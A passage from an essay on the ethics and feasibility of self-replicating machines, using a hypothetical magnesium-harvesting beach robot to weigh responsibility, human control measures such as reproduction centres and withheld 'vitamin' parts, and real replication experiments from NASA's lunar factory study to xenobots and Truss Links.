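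The firm's machines do not learn, so this argument does not fit them as it stands. The firm can predict that each machine will make another, but it has lost the power to intervene, like somebody who has pushed a boulder off a hill.

The firm therefore has a weaker excuse than the programmer. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but we blame them because they could have decided not to drink. The firm also knowingly chose to give up control. A real gap in responsibility would require a case in which nobody could reasonably have known, at the time of release, that they would lose control or that the result might be harmful.

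Replication does make such cases easier to construct. Suppose the machines learn after all, and each passes on what it has learned to its copies. A manufacturer can test an ordinary learning machine and recall it if it behaves badly. Here the machine that behaves badly might be a tenth-generation copy that nobody had tested, and its behaviour would depend on what nine earlier machines had encountered in nine different bays. Copying also takes time, so the people who understood the original design may have died before the harm appears.

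Other philosophers doubt that such gaps exist, or that they matter if they do. One reason is that holding people responsible can mean several things, not all of which require control. If a dog that has always been gentle bites a visitor, few people would want to punish its owner, but people would still expect the owner to apologise, explain what happened, pay the doctor and keep the dog on a lead. A firm that could not have predicted what its tenth-generation machines would do could owe the neighbouring country the same things.

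It is also unclear why a responsibility gap would be bad in itself. If nobody did anything wrong, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserved. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake, but a public fund can still help people who suffer terrible losses in one. A gap would be more troubling if firms built uncontrollable machines to avoid blame, as Wiener's gadget worshipper might, but doing so would be wrong, so the firms could be blamed for it.

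These replies help settle who is to blame, but they do less to stop the machines. Even if a court quickly held the firm responsible for everything, the machines would keep copying themselves. If the firm had kept a working recall signal, it would have used it before the machines reached the neighbour's coast, and hardly anybody would need to ask who was to blame. For replicators, at least, a lack of control is a more serious problem than a lack of people to blame, which matters mainly when it leaves nobody with a reason to keep control in the first place.

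### Whether to build them at all

If nobody can regain control after the release, people have to exercise it beforehand. Joy concluded that people should give up some kinds of research altogether, which he called relinquishment. He told Walker that perhaps "we shouldn't give everybody this kind of power", but conceded that society did not yet have the institutions to make such a choice.

In 2000, Freitas made the much narrower proposal of "an immediate international moratorium" on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware. He defined artificial life as "autonomous foraging replicators". The moratorium would exempt living organisms, for which the US National Institutes of Health already had guidelines, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He also recommended satellite monitoring and a long programme of research into defences.

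The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technology and said he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejects giving up whole fields. He argues that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because it results from a general trend towards smaller components, which many groups pursue for different reasons. He thinks a ban would push the work underground, leave it to less responsible people, and deprive patients of treatments that the same research might produce. He does accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree not to build anything that can replicate in a natural environment or that carries its own instructions for replication.

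Freitas and Merkle argued more sharply that a broad ban would make the world more dangerous. They expected attempts to block the research to fail, and to slow responsible groups more than others because responsible groups would obey the ban. People working on defences would then fall behind those building weapons. They quoted Glenn Reynolds, who said that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London as a result. The example proves little, because almost seventy years separate the law from the missiles and Britain had restricted only its own citizens, whereas a moratorium of the kind Freitas wanted would be international.

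Their argument also depends on defences that work and are safe to use. Joy replied to Freitas in late 2000 that any shield against grey goo appeared "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas had partly anticipated this worry by proposing that the defensive machines should ideally be unable to replicate. Such machines could not become a second runaway population, though filling the air or soil with them might do other harm.

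By late 2003 Joy was saying that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle present this as an admission that he had been wrong. It is a concession about research, but a person can want responsible groups to stay ahead and still want nobody to build a free-range replicator, as Freitas and Merkle themselves did. They favoured a moratorium or outright ban on the most dangerous systems and lighter rules for the rest, much as governments let anyone buy a highway flare but restrict nuclear explosives by treaty. Freitas repeats the proposal in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006). The remaining dispute was over how much of the surrounding research a ban should cover.

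A narrow ban could forbid machines that combine all the abilities grey goo would need, while leaving each ability legal by itself. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group: mobility, a protective shell, stored instructions, a way to break down raw material, and tools to build copies. The ban would not stop everybody, and the Center suspected that some hobbyists would build such a machine for the challenge, as others write computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle accepted that criminals ignore bans, so they also wanted monitoring and defences.

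### What this view implies for the beach

The firm's machine has all five abilities. Freitas was writing about machines too small to see, but this one gathers its own materials and copies itself without help, so it would fall under his moratorium. The objection that bans fail is weaker here than for molecular machines, because a machine full of wires, gears and tanks on a public beach is easy to find before it copies itself, while a laboratory could hide a microscopic replicator in a flask. It would be harder to stop another government that wants the magnesium from licensing the machine on its own coast.

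On this view, the licensing authority should have asked what the machine's descendants would do on every shore they could reach, and whether the people living there had agreed to have them. Instead it asked whether one machine would harm one beach, and the answer would have been no for any beach on the coast. The authority could also have refused a licence until the firm showed that it could stop the copying remotely.

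The idea that replication is a special hazard does not help the firm, which argued that it had lost control once the first machine was on the sand. If everyone knows that such machines escape control, then the firm knowingly gave up control of something that would multiply. A stronger case for a special hazard makes that decision look worse. Joy's claim about the danger therefore does not lead to a responsibility gap, even though both start from the loss of control.

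The view changes what the firm would have had to do to act well. If its machines were like any other source of pollution, a promise to pay for the damage might have been enough. But nobody can set aside enough money for harm with no fixed limit, and the firm could not pay if it went bankrupt. The neighbouring country, which had no say in the release, would then have to find all 2,048 machines on its coast and rely on the firm's country to find the rest. A single machine left on either shore could rebuild the whole population in six years.

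## The view that responsibility remains but moves to the design of the process

On the third view, the firm is responsible for the choices it made before it put the first machine on the sand, when it had its best chance to prevent the damage. People answer for how they design a copying process and for whether they can stop it, but not for each machine the process later produces. Someone who holds this view can agree that copying does not excuse anyone, and that no one can supervise thousands of machines one at a time.

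Eiben, Ellers and colleagues defend a version of this view in *Robot Evolution* (2021). Their team came from computer science, ecology, law and philosophy. They considered robots that evolve as well as multiply, and expected the first partly automatic versions within a decade.

### Second-order engineering and its risks

Robots would evolve in two steps. A computer first writes a specification for a new robot by randomly changing the specification of an existing robot or combining the specifications of two. Printers and robot arms then build the robot. Robots that do their job well are more likely to become parents, so the designs should improve over many generations without an engineer drawing them.

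Eiben and colleagues use the term second-order engineering for designing a process that designs and builds machines, instead of designing a machine for a task directly. The designer of an evolutionary process can explain how it varies and selects robots, but may have no idea why a particular robot has six legs, whereas a bridge designer can explain why each beam is where it is.

The machines on the beach do not evolve, but the firm still let a process it could not steer determine how many there were and where they went.

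Eiben and colleagues identify three main risks. One is the multiplication risk, which is that robots reproduce so quickly that they use up space, energy or raw materials such as water, at least locally. They compare this to a plague of locusts, which can strip the crops from a vast area although one locust does hardly any harm. The comparison suits the beach case, where the licensing authority in effect inspected one machine and approved a large population of them.

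The maladaptation risk comes from selecting robots only for how well they do a task. Robots that need stone might take houses apart, and robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres. Nobody would have asked for this, but selection would favour robots that did it unless the procedure penalised it.

The domination risk is that robots become so much cleverer, stronger or steadier than people that they arrange human lives, as parents do for small children. Butler imagined something similar in 1863. Domination is the most speculative of the three risks and has the least to do with copying, since people could come to depend in the same way on a single machine. Multiplication and maladaptation could happen with much less capable robots. Ants and wasps achieve a great deal through numbers and cooperation, and robots no more intelligent than an animal could do serious harm in the same way.

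### Tracking and tracing

To explain how people could control robots that nobody steers individually, Eiben and colleagues adopt an account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed with autonomous weapons in mind, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control, because someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on can take part in every decision without controlling any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two conditions that must both be met.

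They call the first "tracking". A system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Robots that gather stone from a quarry could fail in the same way. If they would dismantle a house that was closer than the quarry, they are not tracking people's wish to keep their houses, even if they have never touched one.

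The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there would be a responsibility gap if programmers knew a weapon's limits but assumed that its commanders would use it properly, while the commanders accepted responsibility but overestimated the weapon. They add that tracing helps to find somebody to blame and also ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

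Control in this sense does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack controls the weapon, and is culpable for that reason. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

Eiben and colleagues judge that people could largely meet the tracking condition if they built all the robots at a central site. Staff could see how many robots of each kind the site made each day, and computer forecasts would give some idea of where evolution was heading. If the results went against human interests, the staff could halt reproduction. The tracing condition is further from being met, because nobody yet understands or controls such evolution well enough, though studying evolving robots might improve that understanding. Eiben and colleagues also question how far designers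 can answer for effects several generations later, even though people design the robots' genetic code and the procedures that mutate and mix it.

Their judgement about tracking seems generous. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, describe a kill switch of this kind, which leaves every existing robot running. A robot that had started to dismantle houses would carry on after the site closed. The staff would control which robots were produced, but they would need another way to control what those robots did afterwards.

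Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of a coin toss partly answers the doubt about later generations. People who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome. Similarly, designers who choose a random process to design their robots take on the consequences of that choice. But a person tossing a coin knows both possible outcomes, whereas the fifth generation of robots may do something that nobody had imagined. It seems right to hold the designers responsible for taking the gamble, but less clearly right to blame them for every result. A lot then depends on what precautions they took.

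### Controls on copying

Designers can give people a say over copying in several ways, each of which makes it depend again on human labour, supplies or permission.

Eiben and colleagues' main proposal is to separate the robots from the means of making them. The robots may work anywhere, but only a reproduction centre can build new ones. People can then limit how many it builds in a day, test each robot before it leaves, and close the centre if necessary. Building robots again requires human permission and, if people staff the centre, some human labour.

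They can also inspect each design before they build it. The robot's specification is on a computer first, so staff can test it and delete it if it fails. Approving one design at a time works only if the inspectors can keep up. If each of the firm's machines had needed approval, the twelfth round of copying would have brought 2,048 applications in six months, and the thirtieth would have brought more than 500 million. The inspectors would have had to slow the copying to a pace they could manage or approve everything automatically, like the person pressing the button. With exact copies, one inspection of the design might be enough, but somebody would still have to approve the number of copies.

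Designers can make self-replicating machines depend on human supplies by having them need an ingredient they cannot make. Freitas and Merkle call this a vitamin architecture, because the human body similarly depends on vitamins from food. Ellery and Eiben worked out an example for a lunar replicator that would make most of what it needs from local rock. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so people would ship salt from Earth. Without it, the machines could not make magnets for their motors, transparent glass, silicone, or the electrolyte they use to extract metals. A central depot near the Moon's south pole would provide a second point of control by supplying tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material.

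Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that such depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied, and that withholding salt would not work on Mars. It would not work on a beach either, because seawater contains salt. The withheld ingredient has to be one the machines cannot find anywhere they might go.

If operators broadcast the instructions and the machines store no plan, the machines again need human permission to replicate. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes that build proteins without storing any plans. They point out that it also makes each machine simpler and lets operators switch it quickly to a new product. Manufacturers therefore have reasons to adopt this control even if they care little about safety. The control depends on keeping unauthorized people from getting the transmitter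 or the plan.

Several of these ideas appear in the Foresight Institute's guidelines for molecular manufacturing. The guidelines grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, according to the Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Their basic rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". To achieve this, the Institute recommends making devices depend on broadcasts, or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. It also recommends encrypting any plan a machine carries, so that a copying error would scramble it, and keeping audit trails, which cannot stop a machine but can help people find out where it came from.

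The guidelines also suggest programming termination dates into devices. If each of the firm's machines stopped working two years after it was built, the population would still grow, because each machine would already have made at least three copies. A calendar date that every copy inherited would stop them all at once, and a limit on the number of generations would end the copying, as long as the machines passed these instructions on correctly.

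### Release as an experiment

Even if designers build in a way to stop the machines, somebody still needs to watch for reasons to use it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, sets out what this forward-looking duty might include. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be too well established to change. Technologies usually become hard to change because people rely on them, but this could happen with replicators even if nobody wanted them any more.

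Van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He adapts sixteen conditions from the ethics of medical research. The people in charge should monitor the experiment, contain its risks, increase its scale gradually, and be able and willing to change or stop it. They should settle in advance who is responsible for each of these tasks. They should also avoid irreversible harm where possible and otherwise compensate people for it.

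He argues that a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and that the people affected should be able to influence it and withdraw from it. He does not require the consent of every person affected, because that would give each of them a veto over something that might benefit many others. He intends the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and stronger moral reasons can override them.

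A free-range replicator makes some of these conditions impossible to meet. People cannot scale it up gradually, because it multiplies without them. If the firm had wanted to pause at 64 machines and spend two years studying the seagrass, it would have had 1,024 by the end of the study. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which discusses van de Poel's approach, points out that the word "experiment" suggests people can cancel or adjust what they have started. By that standard, the firm could have experimented only with machines that depended on something it supplied.

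Van de Poel mentions grey goo only as an unlikely scenario that distracts from more important problems. The beach example is closer to what he had in mind, because monitoring it would mostly involve counting machines and measuring seagrass.

### What the controls cost, and whether people would use them

Self-replicating machines are most useful in places that people cannot easily reach. Eiben and colleagues recommend evolving robots for deep mines, seafloors and other planets because the robots could develop there without direct human oversight. A reproduction centre reduces this advantage because somebody has to supply it, protect it and decide what it may build.

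Building machines only at a centre also means giving up exponential growth. On Ellery and Eiben's figures, a lunar machine that made two copies of itself in each of thirteen generations would lead to about two million machines. A centre that built ten a day would take nearly 550 years to make as many.

Other controls require the builder to give up less. If people withhold only salt, the machines can still multiply where they are, so Ellery and Eiben rely mainly on their two kill switches and on preventing copying errors. A robot that cannot reproduce alone can still work alone for months, so the builder gives up some independence in copying but not necessarily in the work. Where even a small shipment or a radio signal is impossible, the builder would have to choose between having the machine and controlling it.

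A more serious difficulty is that safeguards bind only the people who adopt them. The Foresight Institute recognised that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent. In a later draft of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most of the rules and built-in controls. He suggests unannounced inspections, compulsory insurance, heavy penalties and an "immune system" that would detect and disable rogue machines. He admits that attackers might turn such a system against itself. Joy had a similar worry about a shield against grey goo.

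Some evidence suggests that voluntary rules can work. After the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review although they did not have to. This is encouraging evidence about researchers who want their colleagues' approval, but not much of a guide to how criminals would behave. An early attempt to involve the US government achieved less. According to Freitas and Merkle, a 2003 bill in the House of Representatives called for a study of safe nanotechnology that would cover self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The version that became law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

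This difficulty affects how well the controls would protect us more than it affects who is responsible. If most builders install an off-switch and one leaves it out, fault is easier to assign than if nobody had thought of off-switches.

People who have an off-switch may not want to use it. Eiben and colleagues note that we respond warmly to big eyes, appealing sounds and certain ways of moving. If people gave robots with these features extra energy, or let them reproduce more often, evolution would favour the features without any robot intending it. Staff might then hesitate to close a reproduction centre, especially if they saw the robots as a form of life and wondered whether switching them off was killing.

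Designers can reduce this problem by making copying stop unless somebody renews permission. People fond of the robots would then have to act to keep copying going, rather than merely hesitate to stop it. Designers could also give the decision to people who never meet the robots. Closing the centre leaves existing robots running, so even somebody who thinks they are alive has less reason to object. A person who was fond enough of the robots could still keep renewing permission.

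Money is probably a stronger temptation than affection to leave machines made of gears and tanks running. A firm that delayed its harvest to get a larger crop might have left a stop signal unused for the same reason. It would have been safer to give control of the signal to the licensing authority, because the authority did not sell magnesium.

### The fault on the beach

The firm's machines are almost the reverse of evolving robots. Tracing is fairly easy, because every machine is an exact copy of a design that the engineers understood, and the engineers worked with the firm throughout. At least one person probably knew both what the machines could do and who would have to answer for them. But tracking fails, because the machines would have gone on copying themselves in the same way even if the neighbouring country had objected in the second year or the firm had changed its mind.

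On this view, the firm was at fault for releasing a copying process without a reproduction centre, a withheld part, a broadcast plan or any other means of stopping it. The fault was complete on the day of the release, whatever the twelfth generation later did. If a second firm had released the same machine and a storm had wrecked all of its machines after three years, that firm would have been just as much at fault, although it would not owe anybody for lost seagrass. Someone who holds that the machines only extend what people do would blame the first firm much more, because it caused much more harm.

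The firm could also have caused the damage without being at fault. Suppose it had fitted a recall signal, tested it on a small population in a closed lagoon, and given the authority the means to send it, but the signal failed for a reason that no competent engineer could have foreseen. Even then, the firm might still have to pay for repairs.

The engineers also helped design the process, and should have made the machine depend on something that people controlled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar division of duties in aviation. Pilots ought to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do, and designers ought to make that check possible. Before releasing a machine, the firm should therefore have asked how it could stop the machines, and its engineers should have told it that it could not.

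## Can any machine yet copy itself without people?

The three views would conflict less if, unlike the firm's machine on the beach, every real machine still needed human labour, supplies or permission each time it copied itself.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, lists milestones for self-replicating machines. An early milestone is a system that can duplicate itself from parts and subassemblies. A later one starts from feedstock, such as metal bars and plates, and a still later one starts from raw materials. The imaginary machine on the beach is at the raw-materials stage. The robots engineers have built so far are at the parts stage or below it.

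### NASA's lunar factory

The leaders of the 1980 summer study had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems because the subject was controversial. Freitas and Merkle recount that NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody look at such systems. Four participants then formed a separate team. Self-replication was attractive because it promised speed. An earlier NASA working group had estimated that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it made only solar cells, but less than 20 years if it also copied itself.

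The team designed a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would level and pave a site, then set up a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. A chemical section would separate lunar soil into useful materials, a fabrication section would turn these into parts, and other robots would assemble the parts. The factory would produce 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one copy.

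Nobody built it, and its figures are rough. The team chose 100 tons as a trial value, partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much, and chose one year in much the same way. Its estimates for the subsystems then added up to between 63 and 146 tons. Freitas and Gilbreath's report calls such figures "only crude estimates" and presents the design as a proof of principle.

Frosch said in 1979 that the necessary technology already existed and that development might take a decade or so. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the work, and in 1983 he knew of nobody who was pursuing it seriously. His forecast therefore never had a fair test, but the much simpler machines that engineers built later suggest he was far too optimistic.

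### Robots that put together finished parts

The NASA team proposed starting with a computer and some robot arms, which would assemble a second computer and set of arms from circuit cards and ready-made limb sections. Later prototypes are quite similar. According to the review *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a Lego robot built by Suthakorn and colleagues followed lines on the floor, found four pre-assembled sections and joined them into a working replica. The replica's controller already contained the same program as the original's.

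*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) described a robot made of stacked cubes. Each cube is about the size of a fist and has two halves that swivel against each other, so the stack can bend. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a stack of four copied itself in two and a half minutes, and the unfinished copy helped build itself.

People placed new cubes at "feeding" stations, and power came through plates in the surface under the robots. The Engineer reported that the robots could not replicate unless the experimenters supplied more cubes. Each cube contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, according to the journalist Peter Weiss. Von Neumann's warning about parts that are too capable applies here, because the robot never had to make a motor or a chip. The experiment did show that a robot can carry out the final assembly of its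 own copy without a person joining the parts.

The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints many of its own plastic parts, and owners have used these to build more printers. But a person has to buy the motors and electronics and put the machine together, so it is an autoproductive system, like the blacksmith's tools.

### A robot nursery and robots that grow

*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which combines printing with automatic assembly. A computer first evolves a robot's body in simulation, and a printer makes its plastic skeleton. A robot arm then clips a "head" containing the controller and battery into the skeleton, pulls the skeleton off the printer, and attaches wheels, sensors or joints. The arm pulls a cable out of each of these "organs" and plugs it into the head. The new robot receives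 its control program by radio.

The project can turn a digital design into a finished robot without human help. But the organs are supplied ready-made, and the robots cannot build another printer or arm. They therefore cannot copy the facility that makes them, which resembles the reproduction centre that Eiben and colleagues recommend.

Angus and colleagues say they are sharing lessons rather than presenting a successful system for others to copy. Many bodies that evolved in simulation could not be built or would not have worked, for example because they would have overloaded the power supply. The team filtered out or repaired these designs, which made the population less varied and better designs harder to evolve.

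*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, in which robots grow by absorbing parts of other robots. The basic module is the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimetres long that can stretch by about half its length and has a magnet at each end. A single link can only crawl backwards and forwards. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster down a slope.

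One robot also helped to make another. A seven-link robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the point where a triangle and a star were joined. The star's free ends could then shuffle into place to complete a new tetrahedron. After the last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new robot had only six links, so it was not yet a copy of its helper. The main experiment had shown, however, that a tetrahedron could pick up a seventh link.

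Wyder and colleagues require a robot with a metabolism to grow without active physical help from any outside system, except other robots made of the same components. The rule still allows people to make decisions for the robot. In every physical experiment, an operator controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. Folding the first tetrahedron was hard enough that the operator had to learn how, and across 37 attempts the team also moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet.

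The team also ran 2,000 simulations, each lasting 20 simulated minutes, in which the links moved at random. None produced a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that longer or more numerous runs would have produced one, and that the links could "grow" without guidance. This may be true, but it shows little, because the chance of success could be very small. Zero successes in 2,000 runs is consistent with a chance as high as one in 670 per run, but the real chance could be far lower.

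### Robots made of frog cells

Xenobots come closest to copying themselves the way living things do, mainly because they are small living clusters of frog cells. Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that these clusters could gather loose cells into new ones. *Mind the matter* describes xenobots foraging in a dish and, when they meet "naive" stem cells, replicating into active organisms of similar form and abilities.

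In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman calls the xenobot a self-replicating robot. He says that making it took careful planning but came down to putting the right material into the right shape, which computer simulations had helped to find. Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it is not a technical description.

Xenobots do not solve the engineers' problem, because the loose cells are already alive when people put them in the dish, and the xenobot does not have to make any of the cells' working parts. In this respect, a xenobot that gathers cells is like a cube robot that gathers cubes, although a cell is far more sophisticated than any motor.

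| System | What it made | What people supplied | Copying achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory (1980) | A whole factory, on paper | The design only | None |
| Suthakorn's Lego robot | A working replica | Four assembled sections, floor lines and a programmed controller | A replica that worked |
| Cube robot (Zykov and colleagues) | A stack of four cubes | Finished cubes, power and restocking | One copy in two and a half minutes |
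| RepRap printer | Many of its plastic parts | Motors, electronics and assembly | Further printers, which people put together |
| Xenobots | Similar clusters of cells | Loose frog cells and a dish | New active clusters |
| Robot Evolution fabricator (Angus and colleagues) | Robots of varying shapes | Printer, robot arm, plastic and finished organs | New robots, but no new fabricator |
| Truss Links (Wyder and colleagues) | Larger robots, and a tetrahedron with another robot's help | Finished links, charged batteries, a prepared course and steering | Three assisted tetrahedrons in ten attempts |

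None of these experiments demonstrated a long line of machines, each building the next without help. Newer robots have also not always needed less help than older ones. The cube robot of 2005 assembled its copy automatically, but twenty years later the Truss Links, which can form many more shapes, needed a person at a keyboard.

### Why the last few per cent is hardest

NASA's team did not expect its factory to make everything. Earlier studies had suggested that non-replicating space factories could supply 90 to 96 per cent of their own needs. The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team's own calculation for raw materials shows why the final few per cent is so hard to supply.

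It asked how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of each element for one kilogram of machine. The answer is the element's share of the machine, divided by its share of the soil multiplied by the fraction that the factory can extract:

*soil needed = share of machine ÷ (share of soil × fraction extracted)*

The team assumed that a factory could extract 93 per cent of each element. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that was half iron would need about four kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its mass. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that was 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms. The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, so the scarcest one determines how much it has to dig. To build a 100-ton copy, it could process about 75,000 tons of soil for the copper or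 have one ton of copper delivered from Earth.

Freitas and Gilbreath's report estimates that a factory built from any of three lists of materials could supply more than 90 per cent of its own material by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Supplying all of it would take 45 kilograms for a simplified lunar factory built from 18 elements, and 2,984 for a list of 84 elements based on American industry. The report concludes that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent may be cheaper. Builders who want complete independence should design the machine around elements that are common where it will work.

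A factory that has the right elements must still turn them into parts. Each new part may need a new machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and every two kinds require, on average, one new kind to make them. Those 500 new kinds require another 250, and so on, until the list levels off at 2,000. If each kind requires an average of 0.9 new kinds, the list grows to 10,000, and if each requires one or more, it never ends. The team argued that the list must be finite, since human industry makes all its own machines, but did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

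Computer chips are the hardest case. A chip weighs very little, but making one takes extremely pure materials and precise equipment that also contains chips. Motors need wire, bearings and often magnets, each with its own manufacturing process, and batteries need reactive chemicals in sealed cases. The factory must also make all of these fast enough. If it could make every type of chip it needed, but only ten chips a year, it might never finish a copy. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and actuators, though they expected this to change.

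People supplied these parts to the robots in the table. A Truss Link, for example, contains motors, a microcontroller, batteries and magnets, and its materials cost more than $200. Measuring closure by weight can therefore make a machine seem more independent than it is. A robot that prints its own heavy frame but is given a small box of electronics may supply 95 per cent of its weight, while people still do nearly all the difficult work.

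Simulations can leave this difficulty out. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) describes a simulated system of six kinds of small machine, built from five types of block, that copies its instructions and builds more machines. The simulation has an unlimited supply of blocks, no gravity, and joints that never break. Some of the blocks push and others glue, so the system does not have to make its own motors and tools. Like von Neumann's scheme, the design shows how replication could be organised once the parts exist.

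Robots also help build robots in conventional manufacturing, which Wyder and colleagues distinguish from robot metabolism. A factory like this might need very few people on its assembly line but still buy its chips, motors and steel from hundreds of other firms, so its robots would be making more robots without copying the factory itself. Anyone judging a company's plan for a self-expanding factory, on Earth or on the Moon, should ask how much of each copy would come from outside and whether a complete round of copying has taken place.

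### Whether self-replication is the right thing to measure

The ability to copy itself is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a machine dangerous. Foresight Institute's short article *Self-replicating machines and risk* makes this point with two versions of Drexler's desktop factory. One makes tiny building blocks from canisters of acetylene and assembles them into products. The other takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them.

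The simpler factory might do a tenth of what the other does, but it would be much easier to design to copy itself. The more capable factory would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to copy itself. Both can make the same range of products, and the capable one can also make the simple one. A government that wanted to acquire the whole technology would find the capable factory more useful, even though it cannot replicate. The article concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a way of judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

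The example illustrates the risk of abuse well, but it is less useful for accidents, because neither factory could run away. According to the article, users would have to buy feedstock for both, and if they stopped buying it, both factories would stop. A better test of runaway risk is therefore whether a machine depends on something it cannot find for itself. Replication becomes important again once that dependence is gone, because if both factories could run on soil, the self-copying one would be much harder to contain.

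The number of people who can supply the missing input also matters. The experimenters could stop the cube robots by leaving the feeding stations empty, since hardly anybody else had suitable cubes. The motors in a RepRap are on general sale, so no single supplier could stop people from building more printers. Truss Links, which are robots that absorb parts of other robots, can use only other Truss Links, but a later machine might be able to salvage motors and batteries from discarded appliances. It could then replicate wherever people throw appliances away, without being able to make a motor or a battery itself.

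### How far people are out of the loop

Engineers have made the most progress in removing human labour. The Lego and cube robots assembled their copies without human hands, and the Robot Evolution fabricator assembles robots of many shapes the same way. But people still make and supply the parts. The Truss Links need more help because a person has to steer them and they have no charging circuit.

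Every working system in the table still relies on people to supply finished components or, for the xenobots, living cells. In the laboratory experiments, the experimenters therefore also decide whether copying happens. The RepRap's inventors left that decision to each builder when they published their plans.

The view that these machines only extend what people do is therefore easy to defend. Joy feared a robot that spreads like a wild species, but nobody has demonstrated one. Such a machine may still be possible, since the NASA team found no fundamental or logical obstacle to complete closure.

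In a convincing demonstration, a machine would build a copy of itself from metal, plastic and chemicals, with no finished chips, motors or batteries, and with nobody steering or repairing it. The copy would then build another in the same way. Several generations would be better evidence than two. People would still deliver the materials, so the test would show only that the machines could build copies without human workers. If they could also do this on open ground, using materials and energy they collected themselves, they would no longer need human supplies either.

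## How fast replication could damage the environment, and whether it could be stopped

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself on open ground, but we can still estimate how quickly one could do damage. In 2000, Freitas estimated this for microscopic machines that eat living things. He called the consumption of the world's ecosystems by such replicators global ecophagy, and asked what would slow it and whether people would have time to stop it. More recent writers have asked how fast an industry of ordinary-sized machines could grow if its owners wanted it to. Much of the physics is the same, but stopping machines that make their owners rich is a different problem from stopping machines that nobody wants.

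### Two hours, if nothing gets in the way

Freitas first estimated how much carbon the machines could take from living things. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, roughly 23 per cent of their weight, so the biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Machines made mainly of carbon could reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms before they ran out of it.

Freitas put the smallest workable self-replicating machine at about 70 million atoms, with a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Drexler had designed a molecular arm that could place about a million molecules each second, and Freitas estimated that a machine with two such arms might copy itself in about 100 seconds. He doubted that anyone could cut this to one second, because faster arms would give off far more heat and make more mistakes.

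If every new part starts work as soon as it is ready, the total mass grows smoothly, and

*conversion time = replication time × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass)*

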